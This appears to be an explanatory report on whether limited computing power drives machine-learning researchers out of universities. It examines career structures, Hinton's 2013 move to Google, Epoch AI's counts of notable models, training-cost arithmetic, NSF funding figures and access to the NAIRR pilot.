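# Academic and industry careers in machine learning: compute, funding and the movement of researchers out of universities

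## University labs, company labs and the claim to be tested

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most machine learning researchers work for a university or a company. For decades the universities led. In 2012 the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, persuaded much of the field to adopt the methods it uses now. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, built it with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Since then the largest experiments have moved to companies, and so have many researchers. Critics call this a brain drain, a net loss of researchers from universities to companies, and usually blame the price of computing.

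Whether they are right depends partly on how each kind of career works, especially who pays for what. Most of the data come from the United States and Canada, where academic careers follow much the same steps.

### The university career

An academic career starts with a PhD, which takes five or six years in a North American computing department. Students spend part of the first year or two on courses and the rest of the degree on original research under one professor, the adviser. Most receive free tuition and a stipend in return for teaching or for research on the adviser's projects. Some graduates then take a postdoc, a temporary research job of a year or more, though many in computing skip it. The next step is the tenure track, in which a university hires an assistant professor on probation for about six years. Colleagues and outside experts then judge the professor's work, and the professor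 either gets a permanent post (tenure) or must leave.

The university pays the professor's salary, usually for nine months of the year, but generally does not pay for the research. The professor applies for research money from a funder, which in the United States is often a federal agency such as the National Science Foundation. A professor who wins a grant becomes its principal investigator, who is responsible for the project and decides how to spend the money. A grant typically runs for three to five years. The university takes a share for buildings and administration. Most of the rest pays for people, mainly through students' stipends and tuition, and what is left covers travel and equipment.

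The same funds pay for computing, so a professor who wants another server may have to support one student fewer. Getting computing also takes time. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 on how AI companies are emptying universities, lists the steps as applying for funds, buying the equipment, hiring engineers and then waiting for a turn on the machines. Each student's income also depends on one adviser, so a student whose adviser resigns may need a new adviser and new funding in the middle of a thesis.

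### The company career

Companies hire for two main research jobs. A research scientist, who usually has a PhD, proposes questions and designs experiments. A research engineer builds and runs the software that trains and tests models, and may not have a PhD. The two jobs overlap, and engineers are often authors on papers. Neither job offers tenure or requires teaching or winning grants. The best-known employers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

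Companies pay in salary, bonus and stock, and for senior people stock can be by far the largest part. It normally vests over several years, meaning that employees come to own it in instalments and forfeit the rest if they leave early. Stock in an unlisted company may be hard to sell. By the start of 2026 OpenAI was offering more stock than its competitors, speeding up vesting for new employees and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Comparing base salaries therefore misses much of the pay gap between universities and companies.

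Professors can publish what they like, while company researchers need their employer's consent. Companies differ in how freely they give it, and this changes over time. Company researchers have the advantage in computing, because they can use chips that their company already owns or rents. They compete for a share with colleagues and product teams, but they don't have to write a proposal to an outside funder.

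Some researchers work for a university and a company at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT appeared, many corporate labs let established academics keep a part-time university post, and professors disagree about whether such arrangements have since become rarer. Others take leave from their universities, including Andrew Hall and Chad Jones of Stanford's business school, who are away this academic year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A professor on leave may formally remain on the faculty for a year or more before anyone knows whether the move is permanent.

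### The computing terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the hardware time that provides it. The hardware is mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first sold for video games. A GPU does many simple sums at once, and training a neural network consists largely of such sums. In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell for *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, Hinton recalled telling a thousand researchers in 2009 that Nvidia's GPUs would make their programs run about thirty times as fast.

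Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Its upper limit is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so eight of them running for thirty days (2.6 million seconds) can do at most about 2 × 10^22. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief by Kevin Klyman and five co-authors published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that academics with any access to GPUs usually get one to eight. The start-up xAI was then using 100,000 H100s to train Grok. Eight chips would need more than a thousand years to match one month of that cluster.

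That arithmetic applies to a researcher who wants to train a very large model from scratch. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data, such as text from across the web, and that others then adapt to many tasks. The initial training accounts for nearly all the expense. A researcher who can get access to the finished model can adapt it or study its behavior with a small fraction of the compute.

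What a university lab can do with a company's model depends partly on whether the developer releases its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the trained model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a university lab can take it apart, modify it and run it on its own machines. Developers of closed models sell access over the internet, and outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. Open weights do not guarantee open data or an open recipe. Apertus offers all three, and was built by two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre, which did not try to match the frontier labs. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a March 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, contrasts Apertus with Meta's Llama models.

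### Hinton's move from Toronto to Google

Accounts of the brain drain often begin with Geoffrey Hinton. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, opens its summary of a study of 42,000 AI researchers with his 2013 move to Google and treats it as the start of a wider shift of research out of universities. His move is a less clear example of that shift than its prominence suggests.

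AlexNet did not need a company's computers. Hinton told Mitchell that he bought Krizhevsky two Nvidia GPUs, which Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom. The group used them to enter the ImageNet photo-labelling competition. The best existing systems had stalled at an error rate of around 25 percent, counting an answer as right if it was among a program's top five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was about 15 or 16 percent. Big companies then began asking to hire the three researchers or buy their work. None of the three knew what it was worth, so they set up a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe in 2012. Microsoft, Google, Baidu and DeepMind (then an independent start-up) took part, and each new bid had to add at least a million dollars.

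They stopped the bidding at $44 million, although Baidu was still interested. Hinton had spent that summer at Google with the engineer Jeff Dean and liked the group. By then he cared more about where he would work than about a higher price. Fortune (2023) gives the same figure for the sale.

In a 2025 conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton said he sold because he had a son with learning difficulties and needed several million dollars to make sure the son would always have a home. He could not earn that much as an academic, and an online course he had tried teaching made no money. Pay had not always been a concern for him. He said he had once accepted a professorship at Carnegie Mellon without asking about the salary, and found himself earning $10,000 less than the next-lowest-paid professor. He did not give access to computing as a reason in either account of the sale.

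Hinton did not leave the university outright. The University of Toronto announced in a press release of 12 March 2013, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*, that Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google while Hinton divided his time, and that the deal would support his remaining graduate students. Google had already given the group $600,000. Hinton worked half-time at the company until 2023, according to a University of Toronto biography. The Varsity (2013), the student newspaper, cited the Toronto Star in reporting his remark at the time that he and his students could work on whatever they liked and publish it whenever they liked. In his 2025 interview, he said that Google would have let him work on the dangers of AI, but that people at a big company censor themselves because damaging their employer feels wrong.

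Hinton's departure is a single, atypical case. He was 65 and famous, he had unusual bargaining power, and he gave his reasons more than a decade later. His case still shows that a departure generally attributed to compute can have another cause.

### The claim and its rivals

The popular claim runs together four statements:

1. Machine-learning research needs more and more compute.
2. Universities cannot pay for it.
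3. Researchers therefore leave universities, or never take jobs there.
4. Students and open research suffer as a result.

The Stanford brief contains all four claims. Klyman and his co-authors wrote that companies have over a thousand times as much compute as universities, that no university in the world can build a system that matches industry's, and that the shortage has helped push leading researchers out of universities. They added that academics without enough compute cannot finish even basic projects that involve building small foundation models.

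Each statement can be false independently of the others. The need for compute is clear for anyone training a frontier model and much less clear for someone who proves theorems about learning or studies an open-weight model. One professor's grant may not cover the compute even when a whole university or a national consortium could pay for it. For example, Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, and the Swiss built the language model Apertus. But in the same week that Princeton announced it would buy 300 H100s, Meta announced 350,000, so universities have little hope of matching companies in scale.

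The claim depends mostly on the causal link implied by "therefore". It also covers two groups of people who may have different motives: professors who resign and new PhDs who never apply for a university job. The harm could occur even if no one left, if students lack the chips to test their ideas or companies publish less than they used to. Others see harm in the departures themselves. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* argues that a researcher's work becomes captive to the employer, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worries that society loses the independent experts it needs to govern AI.

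Four other causes would produce much the same departures. The obvious one is pay. The best-paid AI researchers in companies earn several times what the best-paid academics do, and Klyman and his co-authors themselves say that this difference has led many faculty members to leave.

Immigration rules can also affect when researchers leave universities. US law has long let universities hire foreign researchers on H-1B visas outside the yearly cap that limits companies. A foreign researcher may therefore stay at a university until they get permanent residence and leave soon afterwards, regardless of how much compute the university has.

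Outsiders tend to forget that teaching load can be a reason to leave a university. Professors prepare lectures, mark exams, sit on committees and write grant proposals, and even one with plenty of GPUs might leave to free up that time.

The last rival explanation is that researchers want to work on deployed systems, which millions of people use. Some questions about these systems are hard to study from outside. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had recently hired three economics professors to work on AI's effect on jobs. Labour economists do not usually need to train large models.

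The explanations make different predictions. If computing drives the exits, people whose work needs a lot of it should leave at higher rates than theorists, and a university that buys a cluster should keep more of its staff. If pay drives them, theorists should also tend to leave when they get outside offers. These predictions are hard to test because companies offer pay and computing together, and they pay most for people who can train large models, who also need the most computing. Movement between companies provides a partial check. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that firms offering enormous pay, titles and vast computing still struggle to keep their researchers. A lack of computing does not explain why someone would move from one well-equipped lab to another.

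### Kinds of evidence

No single dataset covers the whole chain. The strongest evidence about causes comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a funding cut, affects some researchers but not others for reasons unrelated to their work. Comparing the two groups isolates the event's effect. There are few such experiments, and each covers a narrow population.

| Evidence | What it bears on | Main weakness |
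|---|---|---|
| Model and budget records | Whether research needs more compute, and whether universities can pay | Lists of large models leave out research that needs no large model |
| Surveys of researchers | Whether a shortage of compute changes what people study and where they work | Respondents choose to answer, and stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Department counts, chiefly the yearly Taulbee Survey | Where new PhDs go, and how many professors leave | Totals without motives |
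| Linked employment records | When people move, and what they earn before and after | Earnings are visible, access to compute is not |
| Publication records | Whether open research shrinks, and who still does it | Work that companies keep secret never appears |
| Natural experiments | Whether pay, funding or a professor's exit causes the change that follows | Narrow groups, often years ago |
| Reported cases | The reasons that people give for leaving | Reporters pick famous people |

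Definitions also vary from one row to the next. One study may count anyone who has published at certain conferences as an AI researcher, while another counts anyone with a certain job title, so their totals will not match. Data sets that allow each person only one workplace also cannot fully record people with two employers. Such a data set would have had to list Hinton under either Google or the University of Toronto for the ten years he worked at both.

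## Model counts and training costs: who builds large models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models, the oldest from 1950. The database lists who built each model and, where Epoch AI can work it out, how many operations the training took. People who argue that research needs ever more compute, and that universities can't pay for it, usually cite this database. Claims that industry has overtaken academia in AI usually rely on yearly counts of the models that Epoch AI marks as notable.

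### What makes a model notable

A model qualifies for the database if reliable documents describe it and somebody has actually trained it. To be notable it must also meet at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
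- the best performance of its time, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- comparable importance on some other ground, in the judgment of Epoch's staff.

Some of these criteria favour companies. The threshold of a million monthly users suits products, which universities seldom run. The cost criterion is nearly circular when the question is who can afford large models. If the most expensive run so far had cost $500 million, any model that cost $5 million to train would qualify, regardless of how well it worked. University labs mostly have to qualify through citations or a benchmark record, and 5,000 citations take years to collect.

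Epoch gives *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* as an example of work it does not count as a notable model. The paper studies how results change with the size of the model and the problem, but its models were small, it has too few citations, and it did not try to set a record. Epoch also leaves out an early theory of neural learning systems that it considers historically significant, because the work involved no trained model. Much academic machine learning resembles one of these two examples, so the university share of notable models can fall sharply while the university share of research falls much less.

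### The counts by sector

Stanford HAI republishes Epoch's counts each year in its AI Index, a statistical review of the field. According to the 2024 edition, universities produced more notable models than companies until 2014, and companies led from then on. The same edition lists 51 models from industry and 15 from academia for 2023. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an essay for the Computing Community Consortium, reports that industry's share was nearly 90 percent in 2024 and that Epoch found no academic models that year. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists 87 industry models for 2025, or 91.6 percent of the total, plus five joint projects between companies and universities, two models from other organisations and one from academia alone. These counts are worldwide. The United States had 50 notable models in 2025 and China had 30.

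An older estimate, which covers only the models that took the most compute, put the academic share at about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent a decade later. The notable-model counts also show the academic share falling at roughly the same time.

The count for a given year changes from one edition of the AI Index to the next because Epoch keeps adding old models as well as new ones. In the snapshot of 12 February 2026 that Stanford HAI used, 119 notable models have a 2023 date, while the 51 and 15 in the 2024 edition add up to only 66. Joint projects account for part of the difference, but Epoch made the 51 to 15 and 87 to 1 counts at different times, so they are not directly comparable.

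The data for 2025 are also the least complete. Epoch adds prominent releases within days but may take months to add obscure ones, and six weeks after the end of the year, few academic papers from 2025 could have had many citations. Late additions may therefore raise universities' share. Academia would reach a tenth of the 2025 total if Epoch added about ten more academic models and no others.

The criteria for a notable model have also changed. Epoch AI's database page still gives an older definition, with a threshold of 1,000 citations and no cost criterion. Raising the citation threshold removes moderately successful papers, many of them academic, and adding a cost criterion brings in expensive company models. Both changes would raise industry's share even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Epoch AI's log of documentation changes has no entry for either, so an outsider can't easily tell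 how much of the trend they explain. They can't explain most of it, because a ratio of 87 to 1 is too lopsided and the older estimate, which ranks models by compute and ignores citations, shows the same trend.

Universities also take part in more models than the figure of one suggests. Stanford HAI's tally by organisation, which counts joint projects towards each partner, lists four notable models for Tsinghua University in 2025 and three for the University of Illinois. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua had 26 each, about as many as Nvidia's 29, while Google had 191. Companies release updated models several times a year, and each can have its own entry. OpenAI had 19 entries in 2025. A university group that invents a training method used in all 19 gets no entry unless it also trains a notable model.

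### How fast training compute is growing

Writers in this debate often conflate three growth rates. The most relevant here is growth in the number of operations in a single training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives fivefold annual growth since 2020 for frontier language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Allen and Taufer write that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months, growing about 5.3-fold a year. The rates are nearly the same, although they cover different groups of models.

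Stanford HAI's overview reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but its detailed findings show that this figure is for the total capacity of the world's AI chips, which had reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Growth of 3.3 times a year is a doubling about every seven months. Over three years, it multiplies a quantity by 36, compared with 125 for growth of 5 times a year.

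| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one frontier training run | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of all AI chips in the world | 3.3× | about 7 months | since 2022 | Stanford HAI |
| Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

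The computation used in a single training run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while, because a company can devote more of its chips to the run and use them for longer, but this can't continue indefinitely.

Epoch also estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5 times a year. This is roughly consistent with fivefold annual growth in training compute, since 3.5 times the money, at 1.49 times the compute per dollar, buys about 5.2 times the compute. The last row of the table applies to a university whose budget stays flat. It can buy 1.49 times as much compute each year while a frontier run grows fivefold, so it falls behind by a factor of about 3.4 a year. If both trends lasted five years, the gap would widen more than 400-fold.

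These figures depend on estimates, since the leading companies no longer publish the details. Epoch works out compute from the hardware and the length of the run, or by counting operations from the model's design and its training data. Where neither is possible, it may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It labels each record confident, likely or speculative, meaning the estimate could be off by a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively. An error of a factor of 3 is tolerable when describing a trend that has multiplied compute about 10,000 times since 2020, but not when describing one company's newest model.

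### What a training run costs

A rough calculation shows where the money becomes a problem. The cost of a run is the number of GPU-hours it needs times the price of a GPU-hour. The example below makes four assumptions:

1. The chips are H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations a second at most.
2. The run achieves 40 percent of that maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. One GPU-hour then gives 1.44 × 10^18 operations.
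3. A rented H100 costs $2.50 an hour, an illustrative round price. Every cost below scales with it, so at $5 an hour they all double.
4. The bill covers one successful run and no failed attempts, preliminary experiments, data, storage or salaries.

The small run takes 10^21 operations, the medium run 10^23 and the frontier run 10^26. Epoch calls a model large-scale if its training takes more than 10^23 operations. California's AI safety law SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

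| Run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on 8 chips | Time on 384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^21 | 694 | $1,700 | 3.6 days | 2 hours |
| Medium | 10^23 | 69,400 | $174,000 | 1 year | 7.5 days |
| Frontier | 10^26 | 69 million | $174 million | 990 years | 21 years |

Eight GPUs are the most that academics usually get, and 384 is the size of Harvard's cluster.

No university lab will pay for the frontier run. The small one is affordable almost anywhere, and the medium one is feasible at a university with a good cluster if one group can use the whole machine for a week. But research rarely takes only one run. Comparing five training methods on four datasets, with three runs of each combination to check that the result isn't luck, takes 60 runs, which cost $104,000 even at the small size. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four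 GPUs at a time, and on four GPUs the 60 runs would take 14 months. The shortage can therefore hurt even PhD students who don't want to build a frontier model.

### Is compute the limit?

None of this proves that more compute would change what universities can do. Two good reasons to doubt it are that AI of a given quality is getting cheaper very fast and that companies themselves now credit much of their progress to better methods.

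In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, hard sciences and games such as chess, over three years. The cost of a fixed score fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Putting 10,000 such questions to a model of that standard would have cost a professor about $3,000 at the start of that period and $4 at the end.

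The price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. It falls more slowly on the games than on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT paper on the same question, puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall may come from investors subsidising users. That would matter less to a professor, who pays the subsidised price, than to an economist studying technology.

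A bigger problem for the optimistic reading is that the 13-fold figure is for running models, and is weak evidence about the cost of training them. A company can make a cheap model by training it on the outputs of an expensive one, but somebody has to build the expensive one first. The figure also holds quality fixed, while the best models keep improving. Falling prices greatly help researchers who use finished models, for example to test how they reason or to analyse medical records. They help much less with research on how to train a model, or on the newest systems.

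Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added the same day that many were far below that number, as 自由時報 reported. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

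Kaplan's comparisons support him. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) relays that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and learns from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these cases are better evidence about where to use compute than about doing without it.

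If Kaplan is right, the fivefold growth rate may also be too high for the latest models. An estimate that infers compute from benchmark scores will be too high whenever a company uses a better method to reach the same score with fewer operations. Frontier models may therefore be cheaper to train than they looked, but they would still be expensive. A run ten times smaller, at 10^25 operations, would cost $17 million on the assumptions above and would occupy all of Harvard's 384 chips for two years. No professor has the resources for that, though a national programme might.

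Algorithmic progress does not make universities competitive again either, because finding better algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because some methods work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. On the cost assumptions above, the smaller test costs $174 and the larger one $17 million. A student who could afford only the $174 test would see a 10 percent gain and might reasonably drop the idea.

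*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a university group with as many good researchers as a company team but a thousandth of the compute, roughly the gap that Klyman and his co-authors describe, would progress at about 4.5 percent of the company's speed. It would need some 285 times as many researchers to keep up. The exponents are a guess. The model also describes work inside frontier companies, so these numbers apply only to a university group that competes on the company's own problem. Most groups don't, and the comparison doesn't cover those that pick a different problem, such as explaining why a known method works.

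Companies behave as if compute still matters a great deal. Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that goes on serving customers, so the total is not a research budget. But a company would have little reason to keep buying chips at that rate for its own experiments if it thought they had become secondary to research.

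Besides compute, universities lack knowledge of the companies' training methods. 自由時報 notes that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each Claude model uses or how much each one contributed. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of which were released without their training code. A university with enough chips to train a model like Claude would still have to rediscover the methods, and the people who know them work for the companies.

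## University research money and public computing

A university lab that needs more compute than it owns can pay for it from a grant, apply for time on a public machine, use a university-run cluster, or accept chips or credits from a company. Governments fund the grants and the public machines. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main funder of academic computer science.

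### Requested, appropriated and spent

Federal research money passes through three stages, which press reports often confuse. The president requests a sum, and Congress appropriates one that can be very different. The funding agency then commits the money to particular grants, and universities draw it down over several years. US fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

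The sums in the table are in millions of dollars and come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), except the 2026 fellowship figure, which is from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

| | 2025 plan | 2026 appropriated | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all fields | 8,826 | 8,750 | 3,963 |
| Computing directorate (CISE) | 933 | no separate sum | 346 |
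| AI, across all directorates | 965 | no separate sum | 655 |
| Doctoral fellowships (GRFP) | 433 | 285 | 247 |

For two years in a row, the White House has asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. It requested $3.9 billion for 2026, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. The White House requested nearly the same amount for 2027, and the House bill would provide $7.0 billion, 20 percent below the current level, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

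NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) planned for $989 million in 2024 and $933 million in 2025. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* proposed $346.27 million, and the 2027 request proposes the same amount. The 2026 law directs NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level, according to Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications. For CISE, that implies a minimum of about $940 million, slightly more than its 2025 plan.

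Under the 2027 request, CISE would keep 71 percent of its infrastructure money but only 32 percent of its research money, which pays for most of the students. The request would also fund a narrower range of research. In the 2026 request, AI accounted for $285 million of the directorate's $346 million, or 82 percent, according to NSF, up from 35 percent in 2024. That would have left about $62 million for all other computer science. The table's AI row overlaps with other rows, so adding it to CISE's total would double-count some of the money.

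Doctoral fellowships are the only item in this section that Congress itself cut sharply. The Graduate Research Fellowship Program pays students in all sciences directly, so a fellow does not depend on an adviser's grant. Its funding fell by a third between 2025 and 2026. If a fellow costs about $53,000 a year in stipend and university allowance, the 2025 funding would cover about 8,200 fellows and the 2026 funding about 5,400. Counting grants as well as fellowships, NSF estimates that it supported 40,200 graduate students in 2025 and would support 13,000 under the 2027 request. But NSF supports only about 4 percent of US science and engineering graduate students, many of whom are master's students paying their own way.

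Money that Congress appropriates can arrive late. By April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, NSF had made 613 new grants, about a fifth of the usual number, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that releases appropriated money to agencies, was partly responsible. Its records, republished by the public tracker OpenOMB in *Research and Related Activities*, show that NSF could use some of its research money only for salaries and legally required payments until it filed a spending plan. OpenOMB gives the filing date as 12 June 2026, less than four months before the fiscal year ended. The same record lists $1.7 billion of unspent research money that NSF carried over from an earlier year.

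The White House (2026) budget tables list NSF's commitments to biology as $801 million in 2025 and an estimated $598 million in 2026, although Congress had barely changed the agency's total. The biology estimate is only a rough guide to NSF's spending on computing, and it predates the plan NSF filed in June.

### Fewer grants, larger grants and cancelled grants

In fiscal 2025 NSF's total funding held steady, but the number of new grants fell by about 20 percent and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. Allen and Taufer conclude that more money is going to fewer, larger projects at the universities best equipped to run them. That may be right, but a change in how grants are paid could produce the same numbers. If an agency pays a three-year grant in full in its first year, instead of a third each year, the same budget covers fewer new grants even when each is the same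 size. The decline would then be temporary. Under the 2027 budget request, the funding rate would fall to 8 percent.

NSF also cancelled existing grants. Granted AI, a company, counts 1,752 terminations in April and May 2025 on its blog. The STEM education directorate lost 839 grants worth $888 million, and the social science directorate lost 320 worth $91 million. All the other directorates together lost 593, so computing was not the main target. These counts cover only two months, and a better source is hard to find. A machine-learning professor in 2025 was much more likely to lose money through a rejected proposal than through a cancelled grant.

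The picture is milder in departments' actual spending than in the requests. According to Allen and Taufer, the 2025 Taulbee Survey found that median research spending in a group of 57 US computing departments rose about 50 percent between 2020 and 2025. Prices rose by roughly a quarter, so the real gain was about 20 percent. Growth was uneven in the latest year. A department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million, up from $28.5 million a year earlier, but spending hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. These totals cover all funding sources, and much of the 2025 spending came from grants made years before, so the cuts of 2025 and 2026 will take time to appear in the figures.

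Much of the new federal money for AI is for using it in other sciences. In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects to share up to $5 billion under its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Universities lead 168 of them, according to Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI. The department's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) includes projects on separating rare earth elements and on the plasma that particle colliders produce, alongside some on AI software itself. According to the list, selection does not commit the department to pay, so for now the $5 billion counts as money requested rather than awarded. An earlier Genesis call, for $293 million, gave applicants about six weeks. Allen and Taufer point out that such short deadlines favour universities that already have teams and administrators in place.

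### Beside a company's budget

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than NSF's annual budget for all sciences. At that rate, the entire 2025 budget of CISE, NSF's computing directorate, would cover about nine days.

The comparison is unfair because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers and leaves out pay, while most of NSF's money goes to pay. It also omits the nine-month salaries that universities pay professors from tuition, state money and endowments, and the computing research funded by other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense. It is fairer to compare spending on computing alone. CISE planned $136 million for infrastructure in 2025, while Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing was running at about $40 billion a year, nearly 300 times as much. If only a tenth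 of that went to research, the ratio would still be about 29 to one, and Anthropic is a single company. CISE's figure leaves out the Department of Energy's supercomputers, which some academics use, so the ratio for the whole public sector is lower, though it would take a great deal of unlisted public computing to close the gap.

### What one grant buys

National totals give little insight into the choices of a single lab. NSF put its median research grant for 2025 at $154,200 a year across all fields, with an average length of three years. Grantable's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* lists awards from $600,000 to $12 million in the core programme of NSF's computing directorate. The smallest of these, spread over four years, would pay about $150,000 a year, close to the median.

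The example below divides up one year of the median grant. The grant size comes from NSF, and the other figures are round assumptions for a US research university, including a 55 percent rate for overhead (the university's share). Federal rules exempt tuition from overhead.

| Item | Direct cost | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PhD student's stipend and benefits | $45,000 | $24,750 | $69,750 |
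| The student's tuition | $20,000 | none | $20,000 |
| One month of the professor's summer pay | $14,000 | $7,700 | $21,700 |
| Travel and publication | $5,000 | $2,750 | $7,750 |
| Rented computing | $22,600 | $12,400 | $35,000 |
| Total | $106,600 | $47,600 | $154,200 |

At $2.50 an hour, $22,600 rents about 9,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one H100 continuously for a year. That would cover 13 of the small training runs costed in the previous section. The 60-run comparison from that section would need more than four and a half years of computing money from a grant that lasts three years.

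The professor could spend the $35,000 on people instead, but it would support a second student for less than five months. So an ordinary grant pays for one student and one GPU, or for one student, part of a second, and no GPU. Lowering the overhead rate to 15 percent would increase the computing the grant could buy to about 21,000 GPU-hours, but the university would have to pay for electricity and buildings from other funds.

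Theorists can leave out the last line of the table and use the money to hire more help. For other researchers, free public computing is worth most of a student's salary.

### How a researcher gets time from NAIRR

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. NSF runs it with other federal agencies and a group of companies and non-profits that contribute computing, models and software. It gives out time on machines and credits for services. It does not give out cash, so it cannot pay a student. In slides from January 2026, Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the process for a research project:

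1. The lead researcher must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, usually a university or non-profit. Most resources do not require US citizenship. The project must have an AI component.
2. The researcher writes a request of up to three pages, giving the goal, the team, the support needed and a worked estimate of the computing, for example in GPU-hours.
3. At least two reviewers assess it in a monthly round. They look at feasibility, the need for the resource and whether the team could start at once.
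4. A committee with a member from every provider matches the approved requests to machines. It may reduce the amount or move the project to a different machine.
5. The researcher hears within three months, and getting an account takes another one to three weeks.
6. The team must use its time within 12 months and make its results public.

A researcher who has never run anything at scale can ask for a start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes about two weeks to review. Teachers can request computing time for a class.

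Nearly four months can pass between requesting an allocation and running the first experiment. Company researchers have queues too, but the wait matters more for a student whose main conference has a fixed yearly deadline. The 12-month limit also fits badly with a PhD, because a student who needs GPUs for four years must win several allocations in a row.

### Demand and supply in the pilot

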